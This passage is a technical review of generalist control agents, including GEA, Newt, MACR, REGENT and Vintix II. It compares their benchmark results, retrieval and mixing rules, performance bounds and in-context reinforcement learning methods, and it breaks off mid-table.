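Gato and JAT started from random weights and learned about images, text and control together. In *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*, Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024) built the Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA) from a language model that could already interpret images. They trained it on 2.2 million successful episodes from suites including Meta-World, Procgen, Atari and BabyAI, then used reinforcement learning in three of the suites.

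GEA writes discrete actions as ordinary words, such as "pick apple". For continuous actions, Szot and colleagues trained a separate network that encodes any motor command as two tokens. One token selects the closest of 512 stored patterns, and the other selects a correction from another 512. Gato would need seven tokens for a command of seven numbers. GEA's network learned its patterns from the training suites' actions, so it may represent the commands of a very different body less accurately.

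Most of the tests that Szot and colleagues describe as generalisation to new tasks are closer to tests on new levels. The Meta-World tests put objects in new positions, and those in Habitat, a simulator of household robots, use new houses. Tests in CALVIN, a robot-arm suite, change the background and the wording of the instructions. BabyAI tests have new grids and instructions, Procgen tests have new levels, and the Atari tests hold nothing out. GEA succeeded in 94.7 per cent of Meta-World episodes and reached 44 per cent of the expert's score in Procgen. Mediratta and colleagues had reached 25 per cent with behaviour cloning on the same Procgen recordings. Szot and colleagues say that GEA cannot control arbitrary bodies or act in arbitrary environments zero-shot.

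They also measured what the original language model contributed, using a smaller version with 500 million parameters and no reinforcement learning. They changed only the starting weights and kept the architecture and control data the same. The table gives success rates, except for Procgen, where it gives percentages of the expert's score. AndroidControl tests how well a model operates phone apps.

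| Pre-trained parts | Habitat Pick | CALVIN | Procgen | AndroidControl | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and images | 57.0 | 48.0 | 24.5 | 50.5 | 84.7 |
| Images only | 34.5 | 13.0 | 24.5 | 28.3 | 70.6 |
| Language only | 9.5 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 26.4 | 49.4 |
| Neither | 9.0 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 14.1 | 44.4 |

In Procgen, the entire benefit comes from the image encoder. In CALVIN, the two parts together help far more than either alone, which makes sense because the tests change both the background and the instructions.

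The effect of training on several suites is much less clear. The mixed model beat models trained on one suite each in all five tests, but by only 0.8 points in Procgen and 2.5 in Habitat Pick. When Szot and colleagues retrained the mixed model with three random seeds, it averaged 49.5 per cent in Habitat Pick, below the single-suite model's 54.5 per cent. It kept its advantage in CALVIN, with 43.8 per cent against the single-suite model's 35.5 per cent. When they trained on every possible pair of suites, data from other suites helped considerably in CALVIN and Procgen but often lowered performance in Habitat Pick and BabyAI.

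### Two hundred tasks with one interface

*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) builds a common interface into its benchmark, MMBench, which contains 200 continuous-control tasks from ten suites, including Meta-World, MuJoCo and a version of Atari with continuous actions. Every observation is a list of 128 numbers and every action a list of 16. If a robot arm has four controls, the other 12 action entries are zeros, and a mask marks them as unused. The mask doesn't show what the four controls do, but a written instruction gives some of that information by describing the body and its controls as well as the goal.

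The agent, Newt, is a world model based on *TD-MPC2* (2023). It compresses an observation into a short internal code and learns to predict how an action would change that code, what reward would follow immediately and how much would come later. Before acting, it uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions. Newt starts with 10 to 40 demonstrations of each task and then learns by reinforcement learning in all 200 tasks at once.

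After 100 million steps, an average of 500,000 per task, Newt had an average normalised score of 0.438, compared with 0.371 without the instructions. It did little better than behaviour cloning in MuJoCo, Atari and Box2D, a suite of two-dimensional physics tasks. Hansen and colleagues suspect that the tasks in these suites have too little in common. Further training with camera images as well as numbers raised the average score by only 0.004. The score rose by 0.125 in RoboDesk, where an arm handles objects on a desk, and fell by 0.029 in the DeepMind Control Suite.

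Hansen and colleagues then tested Newt on 20 held-out tasks. They fine-tuned a separate copy for each one by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations.

| | Before fine-tuning | After 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Newt, pre-trained on 200 tasks | 0.192 | 0.868 |
| Same agent from scratch | 0.013 | 0.480 |

This is strong evidence that pre-training helps with new tasks in a familiar interface, but weaker evidence that training across suites helps, because the comparison is with a model that had no pre-training. Reed and colleagues had included a model pre-trained only on the same suite as the new task, a comparison that could separate the effect of other suites from that of similar tasks.

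The zero-shot score also depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. In six tasks where the arm had to push an unfamiliar object, Newt succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time when the instruction named the object correctly. When Hansen and colleagues replaced the name with "cube", a word from Newt's training, the success rate rose to 21 per cent. In tasks where the arm had to pick up the object, the same change lowered the success rate from 10.5 per cent to zero. Newt had trained on only one instruction per task, so it had little chance to learn what individual words contribute.

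Planning is probably not why Newt transfers to unseen tasks. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called MR.Q on the same benchmark. Like Newt, MR.Q learns to predict the results of its actions, but it never uses the predictions to plan. It beat Newt with the same amount of training and transferred better to unseen tasks, before and after fine-tuning.

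Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, extended the benchmark to 210 tasks and held out ten new ones. This version, MMBench2, provides 427 hours of video for training world models that predict images. On unfamiliar tasks, such a model can misrepresent the current scene before it predicts anything. Given a new maze, it may reproduce the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data, so any plan based on that image would be for the wrong maze.

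Hansen and Wang found that these errors were concentrated in situations that were rare in the training data, and that the model's uncertainty could predict them. They used this uncertainty to choose actions in a new environment, favouring those with the least reliable predictions. As few as 50 episodes collected this way were enough to adapt the model to an unseen environment, and they were nearly as effective as data collected by people. Their measures of success include how closely predicted images match real ones, and a close match does not necessarily mean a high score in the task.

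### Keeping the old tasks while learning new ones

Fine-tuning can reduce a model's performance on tasks it has already learned. GEA's human-normalised Atari score fell from 40.3 to 32.7 over its reinforcement learning stage, which did not include reinforcement learning in Atari, although the model continued to train on Atari recordings. The tests of Gato, the decision transformer and Newt on new environments avoided this problem by fine-tuning a separate copy for each environment, but this produces several specialised models instead of a single generalist agent.

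In *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach one model ten new tasks without losing its ability at the 70 it had already learned. All 80 came from Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite. The model had 100,000 steps of practice in each new task and no further access to the old environments, apart from a small store of recorded episodes. The table shows the share of its original average score that the model kept on the 70 old tasks.

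| Method | Old performance kept |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6% |
| Fine-tuning that also replays old recordings | 42.0% |
| Penalty for changing weights important to old tasks | 86.0% |
| MACR, the method of Shen and colleagues | 93.5% |

The penalty on important weights protected the old tasks but made it hard for the model to learn new ones. Replaying recordings allowed it to learn the new tasks, but it still forgot most of the old ones. MACR did well on both old and new tasks, averaging 73 out of 100 on the new ones.

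To protect the old tasks, MACR penalises the model whenever its outputs on the stored episodes differ from those of the original model, and it limits how the weights can change. Shen and colleagues write each selected weight matrix as W ≈ UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are directions learned in the original training and Σ contains the strength of each one. They keep U and V fixed and replace Σ with a trainable matrix C, so the model can recombine its existing directions but cannot add any. Removing either part lowered the average score on the old tasks, from 43 with the full method to 28 without the fixed directions and 17 without the penalty.

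MACR finds a starting point for each new task by first having the model act at random for a short time. It then finds the old task whose learned description best predicts the resulting movements, and separately the one whose description best predicts the rewards. For a two-legged body that has to run forwards, the best matches were walking backwards for the movements and running backwards for the rewards. In Shen and colleagues' results for all ten tasks, both matches always came from the same suite as the new task. This starting point raised the average score on the new tasks from 67 to 73, but scores varied by about 7 points between runs, so the benefit is uncertain.

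The method also depends on how well the model performs the related old tasks. The hardest of the new tasks was Hopper Hop, where a one-legged body has to hop forwards. The original model had scored only 0.47 and 0.22 on the closest old tasks, standing and hopping backwards with the same body.

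## REGENT: acting in unseen environments by retrieving demonstrations

Whole demonstrations were too long for Gato's input. REGENT keeps its input short by retrieving only the recorded states that most resemble the current one. Its weights stay the same in a new environment. Sridhar and colleagues built REGENT on a much simpler agent that has no trained policy.

### Retrieve and Play

The simpler agent, Retrieve and Play, needs a few expert demonstrations of the new environment. At each step, it finds the recorded state closest to the current one and plays the action the expert took there. Consecutive matches may come from different demonstrations.

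The agent measures closeness differently depending on the suite. In Meta-World and MuJoCo, it uses the Euclidean distance between two lists of numbers. In Atari, ResNet18, an image network trained on photographs, turns the last four screens into a list of 512 numbers, and the agent compares those lists. In Procgen, the agent compares the images themselves using structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two pictures look.

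Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, had already tested a stricter form of copying, in which the agent looks up the expert's action for exactly the same state. In a deterministic environment, this replays the demonstration and works perfectly. Both teams therefore tested their agents with "sticky" actions, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In REGENT's tests, the probability of a repeat was 5 per cent in new Atari games, 10 per cent on new Procgen levels and 20 per cent in new Procgen games. The demonstrations contain no sticky actions, so the agent soon reaches states slightly different from any in the demonstrations.

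### Adding a trained network

REGENT retrieves the 19 nearest states instead of one, along with the expert's action in each state and the reward from the step before. It feeds these to a transformer, nearest first, followed by the current state and the latest reward. The transformer then proposes an action.

REGENT learns by behaviour cloning. For every state in the training data, the software retrieves 19 similar states from other demonstrations of the same environment, and the network learns to predict the expert's action for all 20. The search excludes the state's own demonstration, where the nearest match would often be the previous moment. Sridhar and colleagues used 100,000 steps from each of the 145 training environments. They stopped after one pass through the data because further training made the network worse at using its context.

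The final action combines the copied action with the network's proposal:

π(s) = e^(−λd) · π_copy(s) + (1 − e^(−λd)) · π_network(s)

Here d is the distance from the current state to the nearest recorded one, and λ is 10 in every environment. Raw distances aren't comparable across environments, so the software measures how far states in the demonstrations are from their nearest retrieved neighbours and rescales distances so that the 95th percentile equals 1. Larger distances are also set to 1.

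| Distance d | Weight on the copied action | Weight on the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |

For continuous actions, the rule takes a weighted average of the action values themselves. If the nearest demonstration has a motor command of 0.8, the network proposes 0.2, and d is 0.1, then the motor receives 0.37 × 0.8 + 0.63 × 0.2, or about 0.42.

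For button presses, the rule mixes the copying part's probabilities with the network's. At a distance of 0, the copying part puts all its probability on the retrieved button. As the distance grows, it shifts some of that probability to the other buttons, until all are equally likely at d = 1. With 18 buttons and d = 0.1, the retrieved button gets 0.91 of the copying part's probability. If the network splits its probability between the retrieved button and one other, it must give the other more than 76 per cent to make it the most likely button overall. Below a distance of about 0.066, the network cannot change which button is most likely, even if it puts all its probability on another one, so close to the demonstrations REGENT mostly does what Retrieve and Play would do.

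The mixing rule comes from an earlier paper on learning a single task from demonstrations, *Memory-Consistent Neural Networks for Imitation Learning* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2023). When λ = 0, the rule only copies, and as λ grows, it approaches an ordinary network. For REGENT, Sridhar and colleagues suggest that the rule also makes transfer easier, because the network only has to learn to correct the copied action.

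### New levels of known Procgen games

The Procgen version of REGENT is a separate model, trained on 12 of the games. Its data contain 20 demonstrations of each level, and the agent retrieves only from recordings of the level it is playing. The network was not trained on the test levels, but it can retrieve demonstrations of an expert playing them. The PPO agents of Cobbe and colleagues had no demonstrations of new levels.

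The table gives raw scores for six of the games. The last column gives REGENT's scores on its training levels. Sridhar and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit.

| Game | REGENT, 2 demonstrations | REGENT, 20 demonstrations | Retrieve and Play, 20 demonstrations | REGENT, training levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 11.3 | 22.7 | 13.3 | 25.7 |
| FruitBot | 3.2 | 15.6 | 4.7 | 16.4 |
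| Leaper | 6.4 | 9.2 | 6.2 | 9.2 |
| BossFight | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 8.4 |
| Dodgeball | 3.4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 7.1 |

In BigFish, the score rises with every increase in the number of demonstrations. In BossFight, it peaks at 5.5 with four demonstrations and drops to 4.3 with 16. Each score is an average of only 50 episodes on ten levels, so some of this variation is probably due to chance.

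In Maze and Dodgeball, extra demonstrations barely help, and the scores stay well below those on the training levels. Even with 20 recordings of an expert in the same maze, the agent scores only 6.0 in Maze. The cheese is worth 10 points, so the mouse found it in 30 of 50 episodes. The distance measure may be part of the problem. Moving the mouse by one cell changes only a small part of the picture, so two screens that require different moves can look almost identical. Sridhar and colleagues did not test this explanation.

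### New Procgen games, and why MTT stops at 200 steps

The multi-trajectory transformer (MTT) of Raparthy and colleagues was the only earlier agent that could learn new Procgen games from demonstrations in its input. They trained it on 12 games and tested it on Climber, Jumper, Ninja and Plunder, which have the same buttons and image format as the training games but different rules, goals and artwork.

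MTT's input contains whole demonstrations of the current level, followed by the episode in progress, with no retrieval step. Its training sequences have the same structure, with several episodes from one level in a row, so the network is trained to use earlier episodes to predict later ones.

Raparthy and colleagues showed how much training on sequences of several episodes matters in MiniHack, a set of dungeon tasks built on the game NetHack. They trained two transformers on the same task, one on single episodes and the other on these sequences, then gave both one demonstration of an unfamiliar labyrinth. The transformer trained on sequences scored 0.78 out of a possible 1, and the other scored −0.32.

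The drawback of whole demonstrations is their length. A transformer compares every token in its input with the others, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the computation. MTT's input holds 2,048 tokens. With one token per state and one per action, four demonstrations and the current episode take up 2,000 tokens if each lasts 200 steps. Raparthy and colleagues cut off all Procgen episodes at 200 steps, in both training and testing. REGENT's input contains 20 states regardless of the number or length of the demonstrations, and *RICL* (2025) later limited the input of a pre-trained robot model in a similar way.

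The next table compares the agents on the four new games, again in raw scores.

| Game | MTT, 4 demonstrations | Retrieve and Play, 4 demonstrations | REGENT, 4 demonstrations | REGENT, 20 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninja | 4.1 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Climber | 1.9 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Plunder | 2.5 | 8.3 | 12.3 | 14.1 |
| Jumper | 4.7 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 6.4 |

REGENT did best in all four games, and Retrieve and Play beat MTT in every game except Jumper. MTT was trained on 10,000 levels per game, while REGENT was trained on between 63 and 1,565, depending on the game.

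Sridhar and colleagues think the 200-step limit is probably why MTT does little better than chance in a couple of the games. This makes sense for Plunder, where episodes often last longer. It explains Climber less well, because Raparthy and colleagues report that most episodes in the test games other than Plunder end within 200 steps. In Climber, MTT scores about the same as a policy that can't see the screen. Cobbe and colleagues put that score at 2 on the easy setting and 1 on the hard one.

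The comparison with MTT is also imperfect. Sridhar and colleagues used MTT's published scores, which come from 100 levels per game, while REGENT's come from ten. They could not run MTT themselves because its weights are not public and they lacked the computing power to retrain it.

### New Meta-World and Atari environments

In their main experiment, Sridhar and colleagues held out five Meta-World environments and the same five Atari games as Lee and colleagues. REGENT had a mean normalised return of 0.60, and Retrieve and Play had 0.47. JAT, retrained on REGENT's data, scored 0.02 without demonstrations.

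They also gave JAT the same retrieved states as REGENT, in place of its usual recent steps. This raised its mean to 0.17, still far below what it could have scored by copying the action from the first of those states. As with the transformers in MiniHack, having the right information in the input was of limited help to a network that had not been trained to use it.

The means combine results for four sizes of demonstration set. The next table shows results for the largest set, which had 100 demonstrations in Meta-World and roughly 25,000 to 28,000 recorded steps in Atari.

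| Environment | JAT with retrieval | Retrieve and Play | REGENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Box closing | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Door locking | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Door unlocking | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Hand insertion | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Pong | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Alien | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

REGENT transfers well within Meta-World. With 100 demonstrations, it averages 0.83 in the new environments, about the same as its 0.82 in the 45 it trained on. The network helps most in bin picking, where it doubles the score of Retrieve and Play, which only copies. Retrieve and Play is erratic there, scoring 0.60 with 50 demonstrations but 0.33 with 100, so adding demonstrations doesn't always make the nearest one more useful to copy.

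The Atari results are much weaker, but the overall mean doesn't show this. Ms. Pac-Man accounts for most of the Atari score, and copying alone does nearly as well in that game. In Pong, REGENT gets only a quarter of the way from random play to expert play, and in Alien less than a tenth. These low scores may not reflect a failure to transfer, because REGENT also averages just 0.29 in the 52 Atari games it trained on.

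Sridhar and colleagues excluded two of the held-out games, Space Invaders and Star Gunner, from the mean because their episodes are about ten times as long as Pong's and every method struggled with them. If REGENT had scored zero in both, its mean would have been 0.48 instead of 0.60.

### Is retrieval better than fine-tuning?

Sridhar and colleagues also fine-tuned JAT on the same demonstrations, which raised its mean only from 0.02 to 0.03. The fine-tuning was very light, so this small gain is not clear evidence that retrieval works better. They made just three passes through the demonstrations, at a low learning rate, to avoid overwriting what the model had already learned. In Meta-World, even the largest set has only about 10,000 steps. A network trained from scratch with behaviour cloning, also for three passes, scored 0.004.

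Fine-tuning with IA3, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of scaling factors, did better. After 1,000 IA3 updates, a version of JAT that had trained on five to ten times as much data as REGENT reached a mean of 0.14. In hand insertion, it scored 0.61 with 100 demonstrations, not far behind Retrieve and Play. The result therefore depends a good deal on how the fine-tuning is done, and a more thorough search for settings might have narrowed the gap further.

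JAT was also a weak starting point. The version retrained on REGENT's data averaged 0.28 in the Meta-World environments it had trained on, compared with REGENT's 0.82. Some of REGENT's lead in new environments therefore comes from being a better agent in general.

Fine-tuning can also improve an agent that uses retrieval. When Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned REGENT with the same three passes, its mean rose from 0.60 to 0.63.

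Sridhar and colleagues point out that REGENT needs at most about 25,000 recorded steps of a new Atari game, while Lee and colleagues' multi-game decision transformer needed a million. But REGENT's recordings came from experts, while the transformer's included a lot of poor play.

### New bodies in MuJoCo

The two held-out MuJoCo environments are HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and Hopper, which has one leg. The network reduced performance in these environments. The table gives normalised returns with 100 demonstrations, except in the last row, which gives the mean over all four demonstration set sizes.

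| | Retrieve and Play | REGENT | REGENT after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Hopper | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Mean, all set sizes | 0.164 | 0.008 | 0.171 |

REGENT used the same demonstrations as Retrieve and Play and started from the same copied action, yet it scored almost nothing. The mixing rule gives the network more control as the agent moves away from the recorded states, which helps only if the network's corrections are good. REGENT had trained on only nine MuJoCo environments, and in Hopper and HalfCheetah its inputs represent joints it had never controlled. Its continuous outputs can also range from -10 to 10, so a bad correction may outweigh the copied action even when the network's weight is small.

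Fine-tuning raises REGENT's mean score back to the level of Retrieve and Play, with the fine-tuned agent doing much better than Retrieve and Play in HalfCheetah and worse in Hopper. Sridhar and colleagues expect that training on a wider range of bodies would help. But REGENT seems to have a more basic difficulty with walking, even with bodies it was trained on. Among the environments in its training data, it scored 0.90 in Reacher and Pusher, where an arm reaches for a target or pushes an object, but only 0.05 in Walker and 0.17 in Ant.

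### Which parts of the method matter

The mixing rule is the most important part of REGENT. Without it, REGENT acts like a random agent in unseen environments. Sridhar and colleagues do not specify whether they removed the rule during training or only during play. If they removed it only during play, the failure is unsurprising, because the network had learned to correct a copied action that was no longer there. If they removed it during training too, then 19 good examples in the input were not enough for the network to learn to imitate them in a new environment.

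MTT shows that a transformer can learn to do this without a mixing rule. In some unseen MiniHack tasks, it scored well and usually chose the demonstrated action when it reached a state from the demonstration. Its training was more varied than REGENT's, with about 100,000 levels from 12 tasks. Raparthy and colleagues also found that training with sticky actions helped. In a deterministic environment, the demonstration and the episode to be predicted can be identical, so the network can predict the episode by copying the demonstration exactly. Sticky actions make the two differ, so the network has to learn to adapt the demonstration.

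The other choices in REGENT's design have smaller effects:

- **Number of neighbours.** More retrieved states generally help, but the benefit levels off quickly. The full set of 19 was best overall.
- **Order.** Placing the nearest state first matters a great deal in Atari. In some Meta-World environments, a random or reversed order works equally well, probably because the 19 states are all much alike.
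- **Distance measure.** Cosine distance, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their size, does as well as Euclidean distance in three of the Meta-World environments and much worse in all the other environments tested.

Searching the demonstrations is fast. In Meta-World, retrieval takes 2 to 8 milliseconds per step and the network takes about 8 more, so REGENT can act at least 60 times a second.

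### What the performance guarantee covers

Sridhar and colleagues prove a limit on how far REGENT can fall short of the expert in environments with discrete actions. It depends on the most isolated state, which is the possible state furthest from anything in the demonstrations. Let D be its distance from the nearest recorded state, and let H again be the number of steps in an episode, each worth at most one point. Then

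expert's return − REGENT's return ≤ min{H, H²(1 − e^(−λD))}

This is the standard bound min{H, H²ε} for an agent that copies an expert, with ε replaced by the network's largest possible weight. More demonstrations should reduce D and so tighten the bound.

In practice, the limit is almost never informative. The second term matters only if it is smaller than H, the most the agent can lose. For an episode of 100 steps, this requires

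1 − e^(−10D) < 1/100, so D < −ln(0.99)/10 ≈ 0.001

Every possible state would have to lie within about 0.001 of a recorded one. REGENT's scale assigns a value of 1 to the 95th percentile of the distances used to set it, so about one in 20 of those distances is at least a thousand times this limit. With 1,000 steps, the limit falls to 0.0001. Adding demonstrations may help less than the formula suggests, because the software computes the unit of distance from the same demonstrations, and that unit can shrink as the recorded states get closer together.

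The proof also has a gap. It relies on a result from *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020), where ε is the difference between the agent's action probabilities and the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. REGENT's proof instead uses the difference between two versions of REGENT with different network parameters. Both versions copy the same action, so they can differ only in the network's part, which is weighted by 1 − e^(−λd). The resulting bound applies to the difference from the expert only if some choice of parameters would make REGENT act exactly like the expert.

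In their 2023 paper on memory-consistent networks, Sridhar and colleagues explicitly assume this. The REGENT proof depends on the same assumption, which is left unstated, and it is easy to find cases where it is false. Suppose the agent is at a distance of 0.05 from a recorded state where the expert pressed left, but in the current state the expert would always press right. With 18 buttons, the mixing rule gives left a probability of at least 0.58 whatever the network outputs, so no choice of weights can reproduce the expert in that state.

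Long episodes are difficult for imitation learning in general, not only for REGENT. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that for any method of learning from N demonstrations, there are environments where the expected loss is at least on the order of |S|H²/N, or |S|H/N as a share of the largest possible return, where |S| is the number of states and H is the episode length. In these worst cases, episodes ten times as long require ten times as many demonstrations for the same relative loss. The bound holds even if the agent can ask the expert what to do while it practises.

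A single mistake can ruin an episode. In one MiniHack task, the player has to push boulders into a river to make a crossing. Raparthy and colleagues found that MTT chose the demonstrated action in most of the states it recognised but still scored poorly, because it got into positions it could not recover from.

### What REGENT would need in a new suite

All of these tests used suites that REGENT had trained on. To act in a new suite, REGENT would need the suite's observation and action formats, and these would have to fit its input and output layers. The input layer takes up to 512 numbers plus the reward, and shorter lists are repeated to fill the space. The output layers can choose among 18 discrete actions or produce a list of continuous values. The quadrotor, with 12 observations and four rotor speeds, would fit, but a game with 30 key presses would not. Retrieve and Play is more flexible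 because it can replay any recorded action as long as it can compare states.

A good way to compare states is harder to guarantee. Euclidean distance combines differences without regard to their units. For a quadrotor with raw readings in metres and radians, being one metre out of place counts the same as being tilted by one radian, or about 57 degrees. The one-metre error may be harmless, but the tilt needs immediate correction. The nearest recorded state could therefore match the quadrotor's position but not its angle, and copying the action from that state could make it crash.

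Work with robot arms shows how much depends on this choice. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, tested a more elaborate form of Retrieve and Play in LIBERO, a suite of simulated robot-arm tasks with written instructions. Their agent finds several recorded states similar to the current one and averages the short sequences of actions that followed them, giving more weight to closer matches. It had demonstrations of all 40 test tasks and no trained policy. It succeeded in 91.7 per cent of episodes, while nine robot models trained on LIBERO demonstrations ranged from 71.9 to 97.7 per cent.

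| Change to the copying agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 91.7% |
| Copies only the single nearest match | 78.6% |
| Uses a tenth of the demonstrations | 77.4% |
| Compares raw pixels instead of image features | 57.2% |

Grachev and colleagues also measured distance using the robot models' internal features. With features from the model π0, copying succeeded in 86.9 per cent of episodes, but with features from π0 fine-tuned on LIBERO, it succeeded in only 17.9 per cent. The fine-tuned features still separated one task from another, but they no longer tracked the robot's progress within a task.

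Grachev and colleagues also propose a way to check a distance measure before the agent acts. For each state in a set of test demonstrations, they find its eight nearest neighbours and calculate how much the expert's next actions differ between them. They divide this by the average difference across all recorded states of the same task and subtract the result from 1. A score near 1 means similar states call for similar actions, and a score near 0 means the neighbours are no better than randomly chosen states. The score correlated fairly well with success in LIBERO (r = 0.78), though it could not reliably rank distance measures of similar quality. This check would be useful in a new suite, where nobody knows yet which differences between states matter.

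The need for expert demonstrations may be the biggest practical obstacle. In Atari, Meta-World and Procgen, the experts are agents that other researchers had trained or could train by reinforcement learning in the same environment. In a new suite, someone would have to train an expert or record a person playing. For their MiniHack tests, Raparthy and colleagues recorded their own play on 20 levels of each task. Procgen needs new recordings for each level as well as for each game.

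It is unclear whether REGENT's training on other suites would help once these conditions are met. The new MuJoCo bodies are the closest test so far, since the length of the observations and actions can change between bodies. The trained network did worse than simple copying on them. A fair test in a new suite would give REGENT and Retrieve and Play the same demonstrations, so that any difference in their scores would come from the network.

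## Vintix II: unseen tasks across ten domains

REGENT needs expert demonstrations before it can act in a new environment. In-context reinforcement learning removes this need, because the agent learns from its own rewards. The two main ways to train such an agent both use supervised learning on recordings, but they differ in what the recordings contain and which action the model learns to predict.

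### Algorithm Distillation: imitating the learning process

Recordings of experts contain no learning, so a model trained on them can pick up how an expert plays but not how a beginner improves. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, therefore recorded reinforcement learning algorithms over whole training runs, from the first random moves to the finished policy. They then trained a transformer to predict each action in these runs. The loss is the same as in behaviour cloning, except that the model's input h also includes earlier episodes with their rewards:

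−Σ log P(a_t | h_{t−1}, o_t)

To predict an action late in a run, the model has to work out from the earlier episodes which actions have earned reward. In a new task, its weights stay fixed and its input fills with its own attempts. If the training has worked, it keeps improving on them.

The main test environments hide the goal. In Dark Room, the agent moves around a 9×9 grid and observes only its own coordinates. It gets a reward of 1 for each step at the goal, and an episode lasts 20 steps. Every room looks the same, so the agent has to search. Laskin and colleagues' transformer learned to find hidden goals and return to them in later episodes. A version with an invisible key and door has 6,561 possible combinations of positions. The model trained on fewer than 2,000 of them and came close to the best possible score on mostly unseen ones.

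A second transformer, trained only on expert episodes, failed to explore in most of the environments. When the researchers filled both models' inputs with episodes from a half-trained policy, the expert-trained model kept playing at roughly that policy's level, while the other improved until it was nearly optimal.

The method needs long inputs. Learning began to appear when the input covered about one episode, and near-optimal learning required inputs of two to four episodes. That length is manageable in Dark Room, but four MuJoCo episodes can take 4,000 steps.

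Recording complete training runs is also expensive. For *Vintix*, Polubarov and colleagues imitated them by adding noise to a trained expert:

action = (1 − ε) · expert's action + ε · random action

As ε falls from 1 to 0, the recording goes from random play to expert play, much like a real training run. The resulting agent had 300 million parameters and trained on 87 tasks from four suites. On those tasks it improved from episode to episode until it nearly matched the experts. It also coped with moderate changes in physics, but Polubarov and colleagues concluded that it was "not yet capable" of handling significantly new tasks.

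### The Decision Pretrained Transformer: guessing the expert's action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) proposed the other method, the Decision Pretrained Transformer, in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. The model receives a collection of transitions from a task and one further state, and it learns to predict the best action in that state. The transitions can come from any agent, even one that acts at random, but the target action always comes from an optimal policy or a well-trained agent.

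The model therefore learns to make the best guess the evidence allows, rather than to imitate gradual improvement. In a 10×10 version of Dark Room, Lee, Xie and colleagues held out 20 goals and gave the model recordings of random play with an average return of 1.1. The model's average return was 61.5. If the recordings included a visit to the goal, the model went straight there. A model trained with Algorithm Distillation did worse with the same recordings, because it had learned to improve on the policy in its input rather than to find the best one.

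A two-task example shows what the model learns. A machine has two levers. In task A, the left lever pays out 80 per cent of the time and the right one 20 per cent, and in task B the rates are reversed. Half the training examples come from each task. The label is the better lever, which is always left in task A and right in task B.

| Transitions in the input | Share of matching examples from task B | Model's probability of pulling right |
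|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right lever paid once | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Right lever paid twice | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Right lever paid once and failed once | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After one payout from the right lever, 80 per cent of the training examples with the same evidence come from task B. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model also gives "right" a probability of 0.8, which is the posterior probability of task B (its probability given the evidence).

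If the agent samples its action from these probabilities, it behaves as if it had drawn a task from the posterior and then played that task's best action. This is posterior sampling, a well-established way to explore. The agent still sometimes tries the less likely lever, but less often as evidence builds up. The order of the payouts doesn't affect the posterior, so the transitions can go into the model in any order. For Vintix II, Polubarov and colleagues shuffle them and omit all positional information.

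### How Vintix II chooses an action

Polubarov and colleagues presented Vintix II at the ICLR conference in April 2026. It applies the second recipe on a much larger scale, with 928 million parameters and about 710 million transitions from 209 training tasks in ten suites. The input holds up to 4,096 transitions. The recordings again come from noisy experts, and the model learns to predict the action the expert would have taken without the noise.

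When choosing between two levers, the model can output a probability for each. Continuous actions, such as steering angles and joint forces, are harder to represent. For example, if half the expert drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a model that predicts the average action will drive into it.

Vintix II avoids this with flow matching, a method also used to generate images. In training, the software draws a random starting value x₀ and a time t between 0 and 1, and calculates a point on the straight line from x₀ to the expert's action a*:

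x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·a*

The network learns to predict the velocity along this line, which is a* − x₀. If the starting value is −0.2 and the expert's action is 0.6, the velocity is 0.8 and the halfway point is 0.2. To act, the agent starts from a new random value and follows the predicted velocity in 32 small steps. Some starting values lead to a left turn and others to a right turn, but few lead to an action in between.

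Polubarov and colleagues compared flow matching with a standard output that describes the action by a single bell curve, and trained separate models for each suite. When the models were given demonstrations of held-out tasks, flow matching raised the score from 0.79 to 0.97 in SinerGym, a suite for heating and cooling buildings, and from 0.39 to 0.46 in Meta-World. It was slightly worse in the Industrial Benchmark, at 0.95 against 0.99.

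### What is new about a held-out task

The results cover 46 held-out tasks from nine suites and altered versions of the 11 MuJoCo training environments. How these tasks differ from the training tasks depends heavily on the suite. The table gives normalised returns when the agent starts with 2,500 transitions of expert play and when it starts with none.

| Suite | What is new in the held-out tasks | With expert play | Empty start |
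|---|---|---|---|
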